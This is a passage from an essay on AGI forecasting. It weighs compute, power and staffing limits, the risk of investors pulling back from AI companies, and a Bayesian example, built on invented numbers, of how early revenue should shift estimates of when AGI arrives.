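He expected physical limits at about the same time. AI chips would use at least 4 percent of American electricity by 2028, so ten times as many would need 40 percent. TSMC, which made all the leading AI chips, could comfortably make five times as many, but making fifty times as many would be very hard. Research staff would also run short. OpenAI had grown from about 300 employees in 2021 to 3,000 in 2025, and no field can multiply its experts at that rate for long.

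Todd calculated that if computing power and efficiency together grew by only 50 percent a year, an advance like the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4 would take more than 14 years instead of two and a half. He gave roughly even odds of transformative AI by about 2030, though he admitted that his estimate varied between 30 and 80 percent depending on the day.

Todd's argument implies that AI's commercial feedback loop continues only if revenue grows fast enough to pay for each new step. If revenue grows too slowly, forecasts of AGI would probably move later by many years at once, even if AI companies still had plenty of customers.

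The limit on money may be further away than Todd thought, since Nvidia's sales alone now run at more than $460 billion a year. Many companies share that spending, and some of it buys chips for serving customers, so no single training run costs anything like that much. But it shows that the industry can raise hundreds of billions of dollars a year. OpenAI plans to spend $856 billion on compute and infrastructure by 2030.

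Computing growth has not slowed yet either. 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* cites Epoch AI data showing that the world's AI computing capacity doubles every seven months. This is slightly faster than the threefold yearly growth that Todd assumed, but it also supports his main point, because at that pace capacity would be more than 100 times larger by the end of 2030. Even with much more efficient chips, it is hard to see how enough factories and power stations could be built in four years.

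AI might also replace some of the scarce researchers, if it gets good enough at research before the supply of people runs out. Todd accepted that this could happen, but his argument depends on it not happening in time. He also accepted that growth might slow gradually, and that a war over Taiwan could delay it by several years.

His argument is strongest as a claim about timing. Suppose the chance of reaching AGI depends on how many times effective computing power doubles. It doubles about 3.6 times in a year of twelvefold growth but only about 0.6 times in a year of 50 percent growth, so one year at the recent pace would bring as many doublings as about six years at the slower one. A forecaster should then expect AGI either fairly soon or much later, with less chance of a date in between. Erdil's single smooth curve leaves out this possibility.

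### If investors withdraw

AI companies could also run out of money before they reach any physical limit. *Finance and AI Timelines*, a 2025 essay, argues that investors would lose patience with the companies' losses as they grew, or during the next recession. Investors would then demand profits, and the companies would move staff from long-term research to products such as customer-service chatbots. According to the essay, building an AI that can do AI research would be one of the first projects to suffer, because it earns nothing until it succeeds. Revenue from ordinary products might eventually pay for AGI, but much more slowly.

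The essay also used company valuations to infer what investors believed. OpenAI was worth $260 billion at the time and Anthropic $61.5 billion. OpenAI did not look four times as likely to build AGI first, but its brand was by far the better known. The essay concluded that investors were paying for a future consumer giant like Google or Facebook, and would leave if the profits did not come.

In the comments on the essay, one reader replied that investors had little power over OpenAI's chief executive, and that the company could hardly become profitable without cutting research. Another pointed out that Google, which pays for AI research from its profits, had just taken the lead in the field. If start-ups lost their funding, the work could continue at companies like Google, or with money from the American and Chinese governments, neither of which would want to lose to the other.

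The essay predicted that AI companies would have to turn to making money within 12 to 18 months. They did turn to making money, but investors did not withdraw. Anthropic is now worth about $1.5 trillion, roughly 24 times as much as when the essay appeared, largely because it sells coding tools to businesses. The essay had predicted that the money would come from automating office work such as customer service, which needs very different skills from AI research. Coding tools overlap much more with that research, because a large part of it is writing and testing code.

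Investors could still lose patience, and the industry now needs much more of their money. Business Today reports that they are watching closely whether technology companies can earn enough from their AI spending. In August 2026 Nvidia announced plans with six financial firms, including BlackRock and Goldman Sachs, to raise more than $500 billion from outside investors for AI computing. The amount customers owed Nvidia rose from $38 billion to $63 billion in the six months to July, growing faster than its sales.

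The length of the delay depends on how much of a company's spending its customers already cover. Suppose the spending doubles every year and investors cover a quarter of it, as OpenAI expects them to until 2030. If all the investors left, the company would have to cut its spending by a quarter, to the level of five months earlier. In 2025, when customers covered only 38 percent of OpenAI's spending, the same loss would have set it back by almost a year and a half. A fusion company would have almost nothing left to spend, because it has almost no revenue from customers.

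This calculation is optimistic, because it assumes that the company can cancel its contracts and that its revenue keeps growing after the cut. Chip makers would suffer more, because a customer that stops expanding its data centres needs only replacement chips. Nvidia's sales could therefore fall steeply even if people were paying more for AI than ever. Anyone forecasting AGI from Nvidia's revenue would then suddenly predict a later date, and should check how much users are spending on AI before trusting that prediction.

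### Mixing reference classes

A forecaster may not know whether AI belongs with the goals that arrive at roughly the promised time or with those that recede. Bayes' rule, the formula for updating a probability from evidence, shows how much early revenue should affect that judgement. The numbers in this example are invented for illustration.

Suppose that, of 200 ambitious technological goals, 100 were reached and 100 receded. Suppose also that early revenue grew quickly for 90 of those reached and 30 of those that receded. Knowing only that a goal had fast-growing early revenue would then raise a forecaster's estimate of its chance of being reached from 50 percent to 75 percent (90 ÷ (90 + 30)).

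The answer depends heavily on how often receding goals also earn early revenue.

| Goals that recede but had early revenue | Chance of arrival, starting from 50% |
|---|---|
| 30% | 75% |
| 45% | 67% |
| 60% | 60% |
| 75% | 55% |
| 90% | 50% |

If revenue is as common among goals that recede as among goals that are reached, it is no evidence. The result also depends on the forecaster's starting probability. With the original figures of 90 and 30 percent, a forecaster who began at 10 percent would reach only 25 percent.

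The forecaster can then use the result to weight the forecasts for the two classes. Suppose goals in the first class have an 80 percent chance of arriving by some date, and receding goals have a 10 percent chance. With even odds between the classes, the overall chance is 45 percent. After the update to 75 percent, it is 62.5 percent (0.75 × 80 + 0.25 × 10). A forecaster who thinks 60 percent of receding goals also had early revenue gets 52 percent, so AI's sales change that forecast fairly little.

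The true percentages are unknown partly because there are so few cases. Computer chips, solar power, the atomic bomb and the Moon landing arrived, while fusion, Tesla's driverless car and the general intelligence some hoped expert systems would lead to receded. Early revenue was present in two of the four that arrived and two of the three that receded. Taken literally, these counts mean that early revenue lowers an even chance of arrival to 43 percent. Seven famous cases can't support that conclusion, and reclassifying one or two of them would reverse it. The sorting is also debatable, since chips never had a single final goal with a promised date.

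Failures that earned money for a few years and then vanished are also easy to overlook, so the share of receding goals with early revenue is probably higher than it looks. But very few technologies have earned as much as AI or grown as fast. Among receding goals, such growth may be much rarer than a few years of modest sales. If so, AI's revenue would be stronger evidence than the table suggests, but there are even fewer past cases for estimating how much stronger.

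A forecaster can also count the same evidence twice. Nvidia's sales come largely from AI companies and their suppliers of computing power, so its revenue and Anthropic's mostly reflect the same boom. Applying the original update once for each would raise the chance too far, from 50 to 90 percent. Test scores also overlap with revenue, because customers pay more for models that can do more. Someone who has already raised their estimate because of METR's time horizons should therefore raise it by less than the full amount for revenue.
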